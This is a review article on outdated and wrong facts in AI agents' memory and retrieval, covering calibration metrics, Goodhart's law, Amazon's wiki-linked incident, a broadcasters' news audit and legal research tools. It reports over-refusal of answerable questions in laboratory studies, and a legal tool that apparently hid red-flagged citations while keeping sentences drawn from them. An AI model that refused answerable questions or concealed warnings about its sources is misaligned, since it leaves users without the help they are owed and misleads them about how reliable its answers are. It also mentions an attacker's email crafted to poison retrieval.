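# Stale and wrong facts in the memory and retrieval of AI agents: confident errors and misleading scores

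## How agents store and retrieve facts, and how their reliability is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a request, calls tools such as a search engine or an email client, and acts on what they return. Agents look facts up because the model's training data ends at some date and contains almost nothing about any one firm's or person's affairs. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document collection and adds them to the model's prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. A memory store holds text or records that an agent saved in one session and can retrieve in a later one.

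Memory usually helps agents. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) cites a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, on which an agent with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks and an agent with only a long prompt completed roughly 45%. Du also warns that stale recall can be worse than no recall. Facts go out of date, searches return the wrong record, and notes contain mistakes. An agent that retrieves a wrong or outdated note may repeat it more confidently than it would state a guess, act on it, and save the outcome as a new note.

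### The path of one fact

In an invented case, a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that, among other things, sends faulty parts back to a supplier, Harlow Castings. In March, Harlow emails that deliveries should go to 14 Dock Road until it moves in September. In September, it moves to 3 Mill Lane and emails the new address.

Du describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Slightly simplified, the loop is:

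aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ))

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input x. The function R picks out the part of the memory M that looks relevant to x, and the model π uses both to produce an action a. The function U then updates M using x, a and the feedback o from the outside world, so the action affects what the agent has in memory at the next step.

For Harlow, the loop begins in March, when the agent reads the email and saves a note. Many systems then consolidate their raw records, rewriting them as shorter notes to save room. The shorter note reads "Harlow Castings: deliver to 14 Dock Road" and omits the words about September. Du calls the gradual loss of such details summarisation drift, and repeated rewriting makes it worse. The system then indexes the note. An embedding model, a neural network trained for this purpose, converts the note into a list of numbers called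 a vector. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.

In October someone asks the agent to return a box of valves to Harlow. The software converts this request into a vector too, compares it with the vector of every note, and copies the few closest notes into the prompt. The model reads "14 Dock Road" there and prints a shipping label. The agent then writes back: "Returned valves to Harlow at 14 Dock Road, courier collected."

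The address in that prompt is a stale fact, meaning that it was true when the agent wrote it down but no longer is. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, point out that stale memory can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the memory as expired.

A retrieved note can also be mismatched, meaning correct but about something else. Harlow's billing address would be a mismatch, and so would the delivery address of a different firm called Harlow Coatings. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), another survey, attributes such errors to ranking methods that return memories only superficially similar to the request. A corrupted note was never true as stored. The summary may have joined Harlow's street to another firm's postcode, the agent may have guessed, or a fraudster may have sent the email.

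The distinction matters because a date on the note could expose an outdated address but not a corrupted one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, recommends that every entry link back to its source (its provenance) and carry four timestamps, two for when the fact was true in the world and two for when the store held it. The Dock Road address was correct from March to September. If the agent files the new address only on 10 October, the store held Dock Road as current from March until that day. An auditor can then look up which address the store held as current on 5 October, find "14 Dock Road", and see why the label was wrong. A postcode garbled by a summary would never have been true, so it would have no such dates of validity.

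### Why similarity search ignores truth and date

The usual comparison between a request and a note is cosine similarity. For a query vector q and a note vector d it is

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Only the two texts enter the formula. Suppose the store holds both "Harlow Castings: deliver to 14 Dock Road" and "Harlow Castings: deliver to 3 Mill Lane". The notes share the firm, the relation and the sentence form, and a request for Harlow's address mentions neither street. The two scores come out nearly equal, and small accidents of wording settle the order.

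Yadav (2026) reports in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* that ordinary RAG gave the superseded value 15–40% of the time when it had to answer. The paper reports an error rate near zero for MemStrata, which retires an old value as soon as a newer statement contradicts it, but Yadav's company develops MemStrata, so the comparison is not independent. Yadav also says that RAG cannot avoid this failure "by construction". That is right for ranking by similarity alone but too strong for retrieval in general, since engineers can store dates with the vectors and filter on them. Preferring the newest statement can also introduce errors. For example, if a colleague mistyped an address in October, it would replace the correct one from September.

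Similarity can also misjudge relevance, the one thing it is supposed to capture. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested vector-based retrievers on pairs of documents that differed in a single property, with 250 questions for each property. The retrievers gave higher scores to short documents, to documents with the key sentence near the top, and to documents that repeated the name in the question or spelled it identically. The researchers then combined these properties. For a question about the publisher of a video game, one document repeated the game's title three times but never named the publisher, while the other named it in the middle of unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. On such pairs, even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. The researchers built these documents to be hard, so the figure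 describes a worst case. But a short note that repeats "Harlow Castings" and gives no address has the same advantages.

The language model inside a retriever can also bias it towards sentences containing answers the model finds more probable. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers on pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer. For all eight, retrieval scores correlated with how much more probable the underlying model found the standard answer than the alternative, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52 over 1,000 examples each. A weaker correlation (0.13 to 0.30) remained when the sentence with the familiar answer described the wrong relation.

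Avigad and colleagues argue, but did not test, that such a bias can lead to stale answers once facts change, because the familiar answer is the one from the training data. The bias would hardly affect answers about Harlow, whose address no model is likely to have learned, but it could affect answers about where a famous company has its head office.

### When an error becomes evidence

The October label does the most harm after the parcel has left, because the store now holds two notes that mention Dock Road, the one from March and the agent's own record of the shipment. The next search may return both, and they will seem to agree even though the shipment record's only source is the March note. A courier's collection receipt makes the address look even better supported, but it shows only that someone picked up the box, not who lives there.

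In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when agents save their completed tasks to memory. The agents retrieved earlier tasks as worked examples, and the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more its output resembled the stored output. The researchers compared four policies, all starting from the same memory: add nothing, add everything, add what a language model approved, or add only what matched the known correct answer.

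| Share of tasks done correctly (%) | Hospital-records agent | Driving agent | Network-intrusion agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Add what a model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Add only what was correct | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Saving everything made two of the agents perform worse than learning nothing, and made no real difference to the third. A further test on the driving agent suggests that errors in the stored outputs were the cause. The researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored outputs with the true trajectories. Performance improved at once, and under the add-everything policy the gap widened as the run went on. A deployed agent has no answer key, so the bottom row of the table is less encouraging than it looks. The realistic filter, which relies on a language model's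 approval, helped the hospital agent a great deal but left the driving agent performing worse than it did with its starting memory. Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current models.

Deleting the bad note may not be enough to remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe why in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, and call the mechanism error reproduction. The agent acts on a stored rule and saves a record of what it did, and a later summary derives the same rule from that record. In the Harlow case, an employee might delete the March note in November while ten shipping records with the Dock Road address stay in the store. The next summary of "where we send things" would then restore the old address.

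The direct evidence for this loop is a set of associations between earlier and later rules, which Wang and colleagues present only as consistent with it. They also ran an experiment on storage itself. In all four pairings of model and benchmark, agents that discarded their self-written guidance after each task did better than agents that kept it, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

### Measuring confidence

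Accuracy alone does not show how dangerous an agent's remaining errors are, because that depends partly on whether the agent signals doubt when it is wrong. If it does, a person can check a doubtful label before the parcel leaves, or the agent can abstain, which means declining to answer or act when the evidence is insufficient. Standard retrieval scores do not measure this either. They record whether the right document came back but, as Du notes, not whether the agent used it correctly.

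Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If an agent is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other level. An agent is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy. Researchers get the confidence by asking the model for a percentage or by reading the probability it assigns to its answer.

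Let an agent answer N questions. For question i, let pᵢ be its stated confidence between 0 and 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, accₖ the share of them that are right and confₖ their mean confidence. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

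Brier = (1 / N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better for both. Mean confidence on wrong answers is the average of pᵢ over the questions with yᵢ = 0.

Suppose the purchasing agent answers 100 questions about suppliers, first from the model alone and then with retrieval. To keep the arithmetic simple, it states the same confidence every time. The numbers are invented.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
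|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 60 | 75 |
| Stated confidence | 70% | 95% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.2275 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 70% | 95% |

Retrieval makes the agent more accurate but doubles its overconfidence, from 10 percentage points to 20. The Brier score, which reflects both accuracy and calibration, still improves because the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss in calibration. It falls from 0.60 × 0.30² + 0.40 × 0.70² = 0.250 without retrieval to 0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.95² = 0.2275 with it. A team that tracked only accuracy and the Brier score would miss the increase in overconfidence.

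Whether retrieval helped depends on how the firm uses the agent's confidence. If a clerk checks every answer, 25 mistakes are better than 40. But suppose the firm lets the agent ship without a check whenever its confidence is at least 90%. Without retrieval, no answer reaches 90%, so the clerk sees all 40 mistakes. With retrieval, every answer does, so nobody checks them and 25 parcels go to the wrong place.

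Each of these measures can mislead when read alone. An agent that stated 75% confidence on every answer and was right 75% of the time would have an expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check. High mean confidence on wrong answers does not prove miscalibration, because an agent that states 95% confidence on every answer, including the wrong ones, is perfectly calibrated if it is right 95% of the time.

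### Goodhart's law

Similarity to the request, approval by a model and benchmark scores are all proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the firm's goal of delivering parcels to the right door. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and distinguishes four variants.

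Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal Goodhart. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest proxy value also selects for high noise. If goal and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, the expected goal value is half the proxy value. In retrieval, the top-scoring note out of a thousand ranks first partly because of lucky wording. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values at which the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary documents, more overlap with the question tends to mean more relevance, but the passage with the most overlap is one that just repeats the question.

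The causal and adversarial variants require somebody to act. In causal Goodhart, a person raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, records with a recent "last checked" date tend to be right because somebody checked them. A script that stamps today's date on every record makes them all look fresh without correcting any addresses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. A system selected for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different aims. A fraudster who guesses that the agent will search for "current delivery address Harlow Castings" can send an email with those exact words at the top and his own address below.

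*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to the post that introduced the four variants, argues that the regressional variant does not belong on the list, because the proxy was imperfect before anyone selected on it and selection made it no worse. The original post, Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls this variant the most benign and says that when it is the only one at work, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice.

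In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model optimisation as keeping only the cases in which a proxy for the goal exceeds a threshold, and then raising that threshold. In what they call the benign case, the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more. The correlation between goal and proxy among the remaining cases then shrinks to zero, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising. In the strong case, they construct an error that is prone to extreme values and tied to low values of the goal, and the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises. A loss of correlation among the top scorers therefore does not prove harm, so it is worth measuring the goal itself.

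In the strict sense, Goodhart's law applies only to proxies that optimisation has made worse, not to those that were poor from the start. Similarity search that confuses Dock Road with Mill Lane on its first day of use was already a poor proxy for whether a fact is current. Experiments by Yadav, by Fayyaz and colleagues, and by Avigad and colleagues show weaknesses of this sort. They tested existing retrievers but did not compare them before and after added optimisation pressure, so they cannot show that optimisation caused the weaknesses.

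Training on a score creates that pressure. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) observes that the metrics researchers use to evaluate text and the reward models they use to train systems do the same job, since both score the quality of a text. A metric can therefore also be used for training. Gehrmann recalls that when researchers trained text generators on scores for word overlap with a reference text, the systems learned to produce clumsy language that scored well. Overlap had been a rough but usable sign of quality in text from systems that weren't trained to maximise it.

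For the purchasing agent, the equivalent check would be to measure what share of the answers scoring above a fixed mark contain the right address, before and after training on the score. If the share was 70% both times, the score was always a mediocre measure of correctness. A fall from 90% to 70% would be an example of Goodhart's law, since the score became less reliable after the agent was trained on it.

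## Deployed systems that answered from outdated sources

### Amazon's outdated wiki

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents within a week. One, on 5 March, lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, opening their account pages or seeing prices. After press reports blamed AI, Amazon published a reply saying that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

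A company wiki is a set of web pages that staff write and edit, often with nobody responsible for removing old ones. Amazon did not identify the page, the tool or the advice, so only an outline of events is available. Employees wrote a page about a system or procedure that presumably changed later without the page being updated. An engineer asked an AI tool for help, the tool drew on the page, and the engineer acted on its answer. Amazon says its own systems then let the mistake have a wider effect than it should have.

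In the invented Harlow case, the agent printed the wrong label itself. At Amazon, the tool advised a trained person, but that person may have had less information for judging the advice than a reader of the wiki page. A wiki page usually shows the date of its last edit, and an answer based on it may not. If the tool "inferred" its advice instead of quoting it, an engineer who searched the wiki for the same advice might not have found it. The tool may have reasoned correctly from an old page, or it may have misread a page that happened to be old. Updating the page would fix only the first problem.

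Amazon calls the episode a "user error" whose cause was "unrelated to AI". That is hard to reconcile with its own description, unless "cause" means only the missing limit on how far one mistake could spread. The engineer would probably have received better advice if the page had been current, though tighter limits would also have reduced the harm. Amazon sells AI tools, so it has a reason to emphasize the missing limit.

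*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a *Fortune* article, relays a less reassuring account from the *Financial Times*. Amazon staff had prepared a document for a 10 March meeting about the outages. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of the previous year. The newspaper, which had seen both versions, reported that someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* quotes more of the same reporting, including a remark in the meeting notes that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI tools were "not yet fully established".

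These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon denied that AI-written code contributed to a few outages during one week. The deleted line covered several months and a broader category, AI-assisted changes. An engineer who alters a setting on a tool's advice makes an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code, so the wiki incident is consistent with both accounts. The deletion does not show how many other incidents were, since an editor might have removed the line because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

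Tom's Hardware, following the *Financial Times*, reports that senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says it introduced no such requirement.

These accounts also do not establish that the wiki page caused the six-hour outage. The headline of Roytburg's article links the website's crashes to the old wiki, but neither the article nor Amazon's reply identifies the incident in which the engineer took the bad advice. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon attributed the six-hour disruption to a faulty code deployment. Bad advice can lead to a faulty deployment, so the two explanations are compatible.

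### The limits of an incident report

The Amazon case shows that information from an outdated page can get past an AI tool and a professional engineer into a live system at a very large technology company, but not how often this happens. Estimating the frequency would require knowing how many times engineers consulted such tools and how many of the answers drew on old pages.

Published incidents are also an unrepresentative sample of errors, because they leave out most of the harmless ones and probably many harmful ones. When an engineer notices that the advice is out of date and ignores it, no outage follows and nobody writes a report. If the engineer follows it and the damage is small, the company has little reason to tell the public. Amazon described the wiki episode only when rebutting a newspaper.

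Amazon also didn't say in its reply how sure the tool sounded. The tool might have warned that the page was three years old. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, describes the advice as "confident but incorrect" without citing evidence that it was confident. It also treats the disputed rule on senior-engineer reviews as fact. Even a transcript would not settle whether the tool was overconfident, because nobody can measure calibration from a single answer.

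Finally, the engineer might have made the same mistake without any AI, by opening the page and believing it. Amazon could test this by giving comparable engineers the same task with the old page alone, with the tool and the old page, and with the tool and a corrected page. Controlled tests of models can compare stale and current evidence in this way, but a single incident provides no such comparison.

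### Outdated answers about the news

An audit can measure how often assistants give wrong answers, which a single incident cannot, because the auditors choose the questions and count all the answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports an audit by 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, organised by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The broadcasters put 30 common questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, mostly in late May and early June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added editorial comment.

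The journalists found at least one significant problem, not always a factual error, in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing sources and sources that did not support the claim. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, affected 20%. The four assistants had similar rates of significant inaccuracy, between 18% and 22%, but Gemini did far worse overall because 72% of its answers had serious sourcing problems.

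The EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems but does not report a separate percentage for it. In one of its examples, Copilot was asked whether to worry about bird flu and replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006.

In other cases the right information was available. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the current pope. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Also in May 2025, Gemini treated Donald Trump's return to office as only a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Better retrieval could not have fixed that answer, because Gemini had already found a current source.

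ChatGPT also cited an irrelevant source for its answer about the pope, a Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster whose journalists had asked the question. The model may have taken the outdated answer from its training data and added the link without using it as a source. The auditors saw only the finished answers, so they could not trace how the assistants had produced them.

Results for individual questions give some support to the idea that answers are worse when facts change over time. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, against 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. Early reports of a disaster give figures that later reports replace, and Yle's reviewers observed that assistants combined articles from different dates. But the questions also differed in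 other ways. The rate was 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", a question whose difficulty has little to do with dates.

The audit did not measure calibration either, but it provides more evidence about confidence than the Amazon case. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the full set of 3,113 questions (0.5%), which included local ones. In an earlier BBC study, which used answers from December 2024, they refused 3%. Reviewers also complained of an authoritative tone. Two astronauts had spent about nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, but when Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that any had been and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film.

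Such errors matter because of the size of the audience. The EBU cites a survey in which about 7% of people used AI assistants for news each week. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

Three features of the audit limit what can be concluded from its percentages. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use their own journalism where possible, which ordinary users seldom do, and this may have changed which pages the assistants found. The graders worked for the organisations whose material they were checking, so they knew enough to spot distorted reports, but their employers have an interest in the result because the EBU uses it to argue for more control over how AI companies use news. Nobody gave the same questions to people with a search engine, so the audit cannot show whether people would have mistaken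 old articles for new ones less often than the assistants did.

The product versions also date from mid-2025. The auditors used the free versions. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, Gemini ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Copilot and Perplexity ran on default models not named in the report.

The audit partly repeated an earlier one. The share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Significant inaccuracies fell less, from 31% to 25%, a change that could be due to chance, given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The comparison is rough because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, says in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

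### Legal research tools that relied on overruled law

Publishers of curated legal databases track which decisions still stand, so retrieval from these databases might be expected to avoid the outdated answers that old pages on the open web can cause. Vendors encouraged this expectation. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that RAG reduced hallucinations there "to nearly zero", and its competitor LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

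*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims with 202 questions, registered in advance so that the researchers could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. It compared three commercial products with GPT-4, which answered without retrieval. It counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition is broader than the vendors' because it includes citations to real cases that don't support the answer.

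By this measure, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives GPT-4's rate as 43%. Retrieval seems to have helped, but the rates remained well above zero. However, the researchers told GPT-4, but not the commercial tools, not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. This may have raised GPT-4's error rate, and it means the study can't show whether retrieval makes a model sound more confident.

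A tool can also have a low error rate because it answers few questions. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to 62% of the questions, either declining to answer, failing to address the question or leaving out citations. Only 19% of its responses were both correct and properly supported, so roughly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Abstaining is useful when a tool does it on questions it would get wrong, and this one evidently still answered many of those.

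Some of the errors involved law that courts had since overturned. In *Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not place an "undue burden" on access to abortion before a fetus is viable. The Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, but when the researchers asked about abortion restrictions in 2024, Lexis+ AI still applied the undue-burden test. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real, later case that no court had overturned, but relied on a passage in it describing *Casey*. A lawyer who checked only whether *Reynolds* was still valid would have missed the error.

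Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake about abortion while citing three articles that all discussed the overruling of *Casey*. One of them mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. When Lexis+ AI described a Californian rule on searching cars without a warrant, it cited as support the decision that had abolished the rule. A filter that preferred recent documents would not have prevented either error, because both tools were already citing the recent documents. A court that abandons a rule normally has to describe it first, so the tool has to distinguish statements of current law from descriptions of the old law.

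Magesh and colleagues grouped overruled law with other "inapplicable authority", such as a case from the wrong court or under the wrong statute. Inapplicable authority contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 23% of Westlaw's. Multiplying these shares by each tool's overall hallucination rate gives roughly 6–8% of all questions for each tool. Magesh and colleagues did not report how much of that involved overruled decisions.

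The researchers deliberately wrote difficult questions, including 70 about changing law or differences between courts, and they state that their rates are not estimates for all the questions lawyers ask. Their answer key could also go out of date. They marked one answer false because it said that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, where the appeals court had struck down a federal ban on possession in 2023. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, about two months after the test.

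The tests took place between March and May 2024, and the journal published the article in April 2025. LLRX, a web journal for legal researchers, still cited the figures in its February 2026 review and pointed out the age of the tools. A second article there, *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), advises readers to treat the study with caution because it appears to describe older versions. The products were changing even during the tests, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the same brands perform now.

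Westlaw's KeyCite service puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law, but the study's researchers repeatedly saw Westlaw's AI tool state a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. In one answer, about a doctrine on the powers of certain courts, an uncited sentence matched the wording of a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled. The decision appeared only in the list of search results below the answer. This observation concerns the tool's design, so it would matter in any version that kept that design.

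Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote its answer first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case with a red flag, but they could not inspect the software to confirm this. If they are right, the filter removed the warning but left the erroneous sentences that came from the flagged cases. This would be an example of causal Goodhart, because the absence of flagged citations is normally a sign of sound law but stops being one when software deletes the flagged ones.

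The researchers did not test lawyers on the same questions, so the study cannot show whether they would have relied on fewer overruled cases. Westlaw would at least have shown the red flag to a lawyer who opened the Missouri decision there.

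## Answering from irrelevant, incomplete or outdated documents

Laboratory experiments can show whether retrieved documents make a model more confident, which the news audit and the legal study could not. Researchers keep the question fixed, choose which passages go into the prompt, and record whether the model answers, whether it is right and how confident it is.

### Ten passages that do not help

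*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) crosses two conditions: whether a model can answer a question on its own, and whether the passages in its prompt contain the answer. Ideally, a model answers if it knows the answer or can find it in a passage, and refuses otherwise.

To find out what a model knew, the researchers asked it each question repeatedly without passages and sorted the questions into four grades, from "highly known" to "unknown". They decided that the model should answer questions in the top two grades and refuse those in the bottom two. They tested a small Llama model in English and a small Qwen model in Chinese, using simple questions with short factual answers. The helpful passages came with the test sets. The researchers found the irrelevant passages by searching for text that resembled the question in wording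 and meaning but did not help to answer it. In the Harlow case, such a passage would be a note about Harlow Coatings that did not help to answer the question.

They measured confidence in nine ways. For the agreement measure, they sampled 16 answers to the same question and took the share that matched the most common one, so if 12 of the 16 gave the same year, confidence in that year was 75%. For other measures, they asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives Brier scores for agreement and for one of the four prompts that asked for a percentage.

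| Brier score (lower is better) | No passages | Ten irrelevant | One helpful, nine irrelevant | One helpful, nineteen irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, agreement | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| English, stated | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.042 |
| Chinese, agreement | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.075 |
| Chinese, stated | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 | 0.124 |

Measured by agreement, the English score fell from 0.192 to 0.026 when just one of the ten passages was helpful. Adding ten more irrelevant passages made almost no difference, so the presence of the answer mattered more than the amount of surrounding text.

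Purely irrelevant passages do less consistent harm. For agreement, the harm is clear in English but tiny in Chinese. For stated confidence, the score improved in both languages with all four prompts. That doesn't mean irrelevant text made the models better at judging their own answers, because Zhou and colleagues scored only the questions the model answered, and it refused many more when given ten irrelevant passages.

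The researchers also plotted confidence against accuracy. Without passages, the model was slightly underconfident on the questions it knew best and overconfident on the rest. With ten irrelevant passages, it became strongly overconfident. With one helpful passage, it was underconfident on most questions. Underconfidence is much less harmful, since a clerk relying on the model would make an unnecessary check rather than lose a parcel.

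### Refusing questions the model could have answered

Zhou and colleagues call the opposite error over-refusal, and measure it as the share of questions that a model refuses but should answer. In their results, Qwen-2.5-7B makes both errors.

| Qwen-2.5-7B | No passages | Ten irrelevant | One helpful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions it refused | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| Known questions it got wrong | 21.7% | 50.0% | 1.3% |
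| Share of its answers that were right | 41.1% | 16.8% | 86.3% |

On its own, the model got about 78% of the known questions right. With ten irrelevant passages it got fewer than 15% right, because it refused a third of them and answered half wrongly. Only about half of its refusals were on questions it should have refused. If a purchasing agent with this fault searched for the dialling code for France and got ten notes about French suppliers, it might tell a clerk that it doesn't know the code.

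Leaving out refusals therefore hides much of the damage. For Qwen, adding irrelevant passages raised the agreement score without refusals from 0.250 to 0.261, but raised an overall Brier score that includes refusals from 0.245 to 0.325.

The researchers then tried to reduce over-refusal through training. R-tuning, a standard method, trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. With ten irrelevant passages in the prompt, it raised over-refusal from 35.5% to 67.8%. A different method put irrelevant passages into the training prompts and trained the model to answer the questions it could answer on its own and refuse the rest. Over-refusal fell to 27.0%, and the share of outputs that were either correct answers or justified refusals rose from 29% to 62%. But when a helpful passage was present, the trained model refused 17.1% of the questions it could answer on its own, compared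 with none before training.

Training with only helpful passages reduced over-refusal to zero because the model then answered every question, but it got 40% right. A team that compared models by over-refusal alone would choose this model.

The best-performing remedy compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. If the model is sure enough on its own, the system can use that answer and ignore the passages. If not, the change in uncertainty indicates whether the passages supplied the missing information, and the system considers refusing only when neither source seems to have the answer. Applied to the model trained on irrelevant passages, this method gave 72.9% right answers or justified refusals, with over-refusal at 17.6%, compared with 67.3% and 46.2% for a single confidence threshold. These figures come from prompts that contained only irrelevant passages, where ignoring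 the passages is always correct. A model that is confident in an outdated answer, as several assistants were about the pope, could pass the first check and ignore a passage with the right answer.

### Passages that contradict each other

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *NAACL*), whose training method is now called NOVA, tested passages that argue for a wrong answer as well as passages that are merely irrelevant. For each question, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write three kinds of misleading passages: contradictory ones that support a specific wrong answer, related ones that share the topic but can't settle the question, and ones on a different subject. The models being tested then read either the correct passage alone or the correct passage plus two misleading passages of the same kind, and gave an answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%.

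The table shows expected calibration error, averaged over four sets of questions. The ranges cover the three possible positions of the correct passage.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Plus two irrelevant | 0.162–0.164 | 0.116–0.124 |
| Plus two related | 0.139–0.145 | 0.127–0.137 |
| Plus two contradictory | 0.445–0.525 | 0.462–0.509 |

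In Liu and colleagues' measurements, models given contradictory evidence were on average about as confident as they were with the correct passage alone, although the abstract says that such evidence inflates certainty. The models became overconfident because they were right less often and did not lower their confidence to match. Irrelevant and related passages did raise average confidence, even though they had no bearing on the answer.

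The contradictory condition is harsh because it has two false passages and only one true one, and Gemini was instructed to make the false ones sound factual. A person with no other source might also pick the wrong answer, but would have good reason to doubt it.

The training method tries to teach that caution through three rules. The model should ignore irrelevant passages, disregard passages that contradict each other and answer from its own knowledge instead, and do the same if no passage helps. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each training question. Each response included a judgement of every passage, an answer and a confidence level. The researchers discarded responses that misjudged the passages or did not apply the rules. From the rest, they kept one response per question, choosing the one whose confidence was closest to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. This left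 about 2,000 examples for training.

Across four models, average calibration error fell by between 0.09 and 0.15, to between 0.26 and 0.34. That is still high, since Liu and colleagues treat anything above 0.25 as unsatisfactory. Calibration error also fell for all four models on passages from an ordinary Wikipedia search, with the largest drop for Llama, from 0.472 to 0.193. Training on the same answers and confidence figures without the reasoning about passages helped two models less and made the other two worse, so judging the passages seems to matter. Accuracy rose by one to two percentage points for three models and fell by about five points for Llama.

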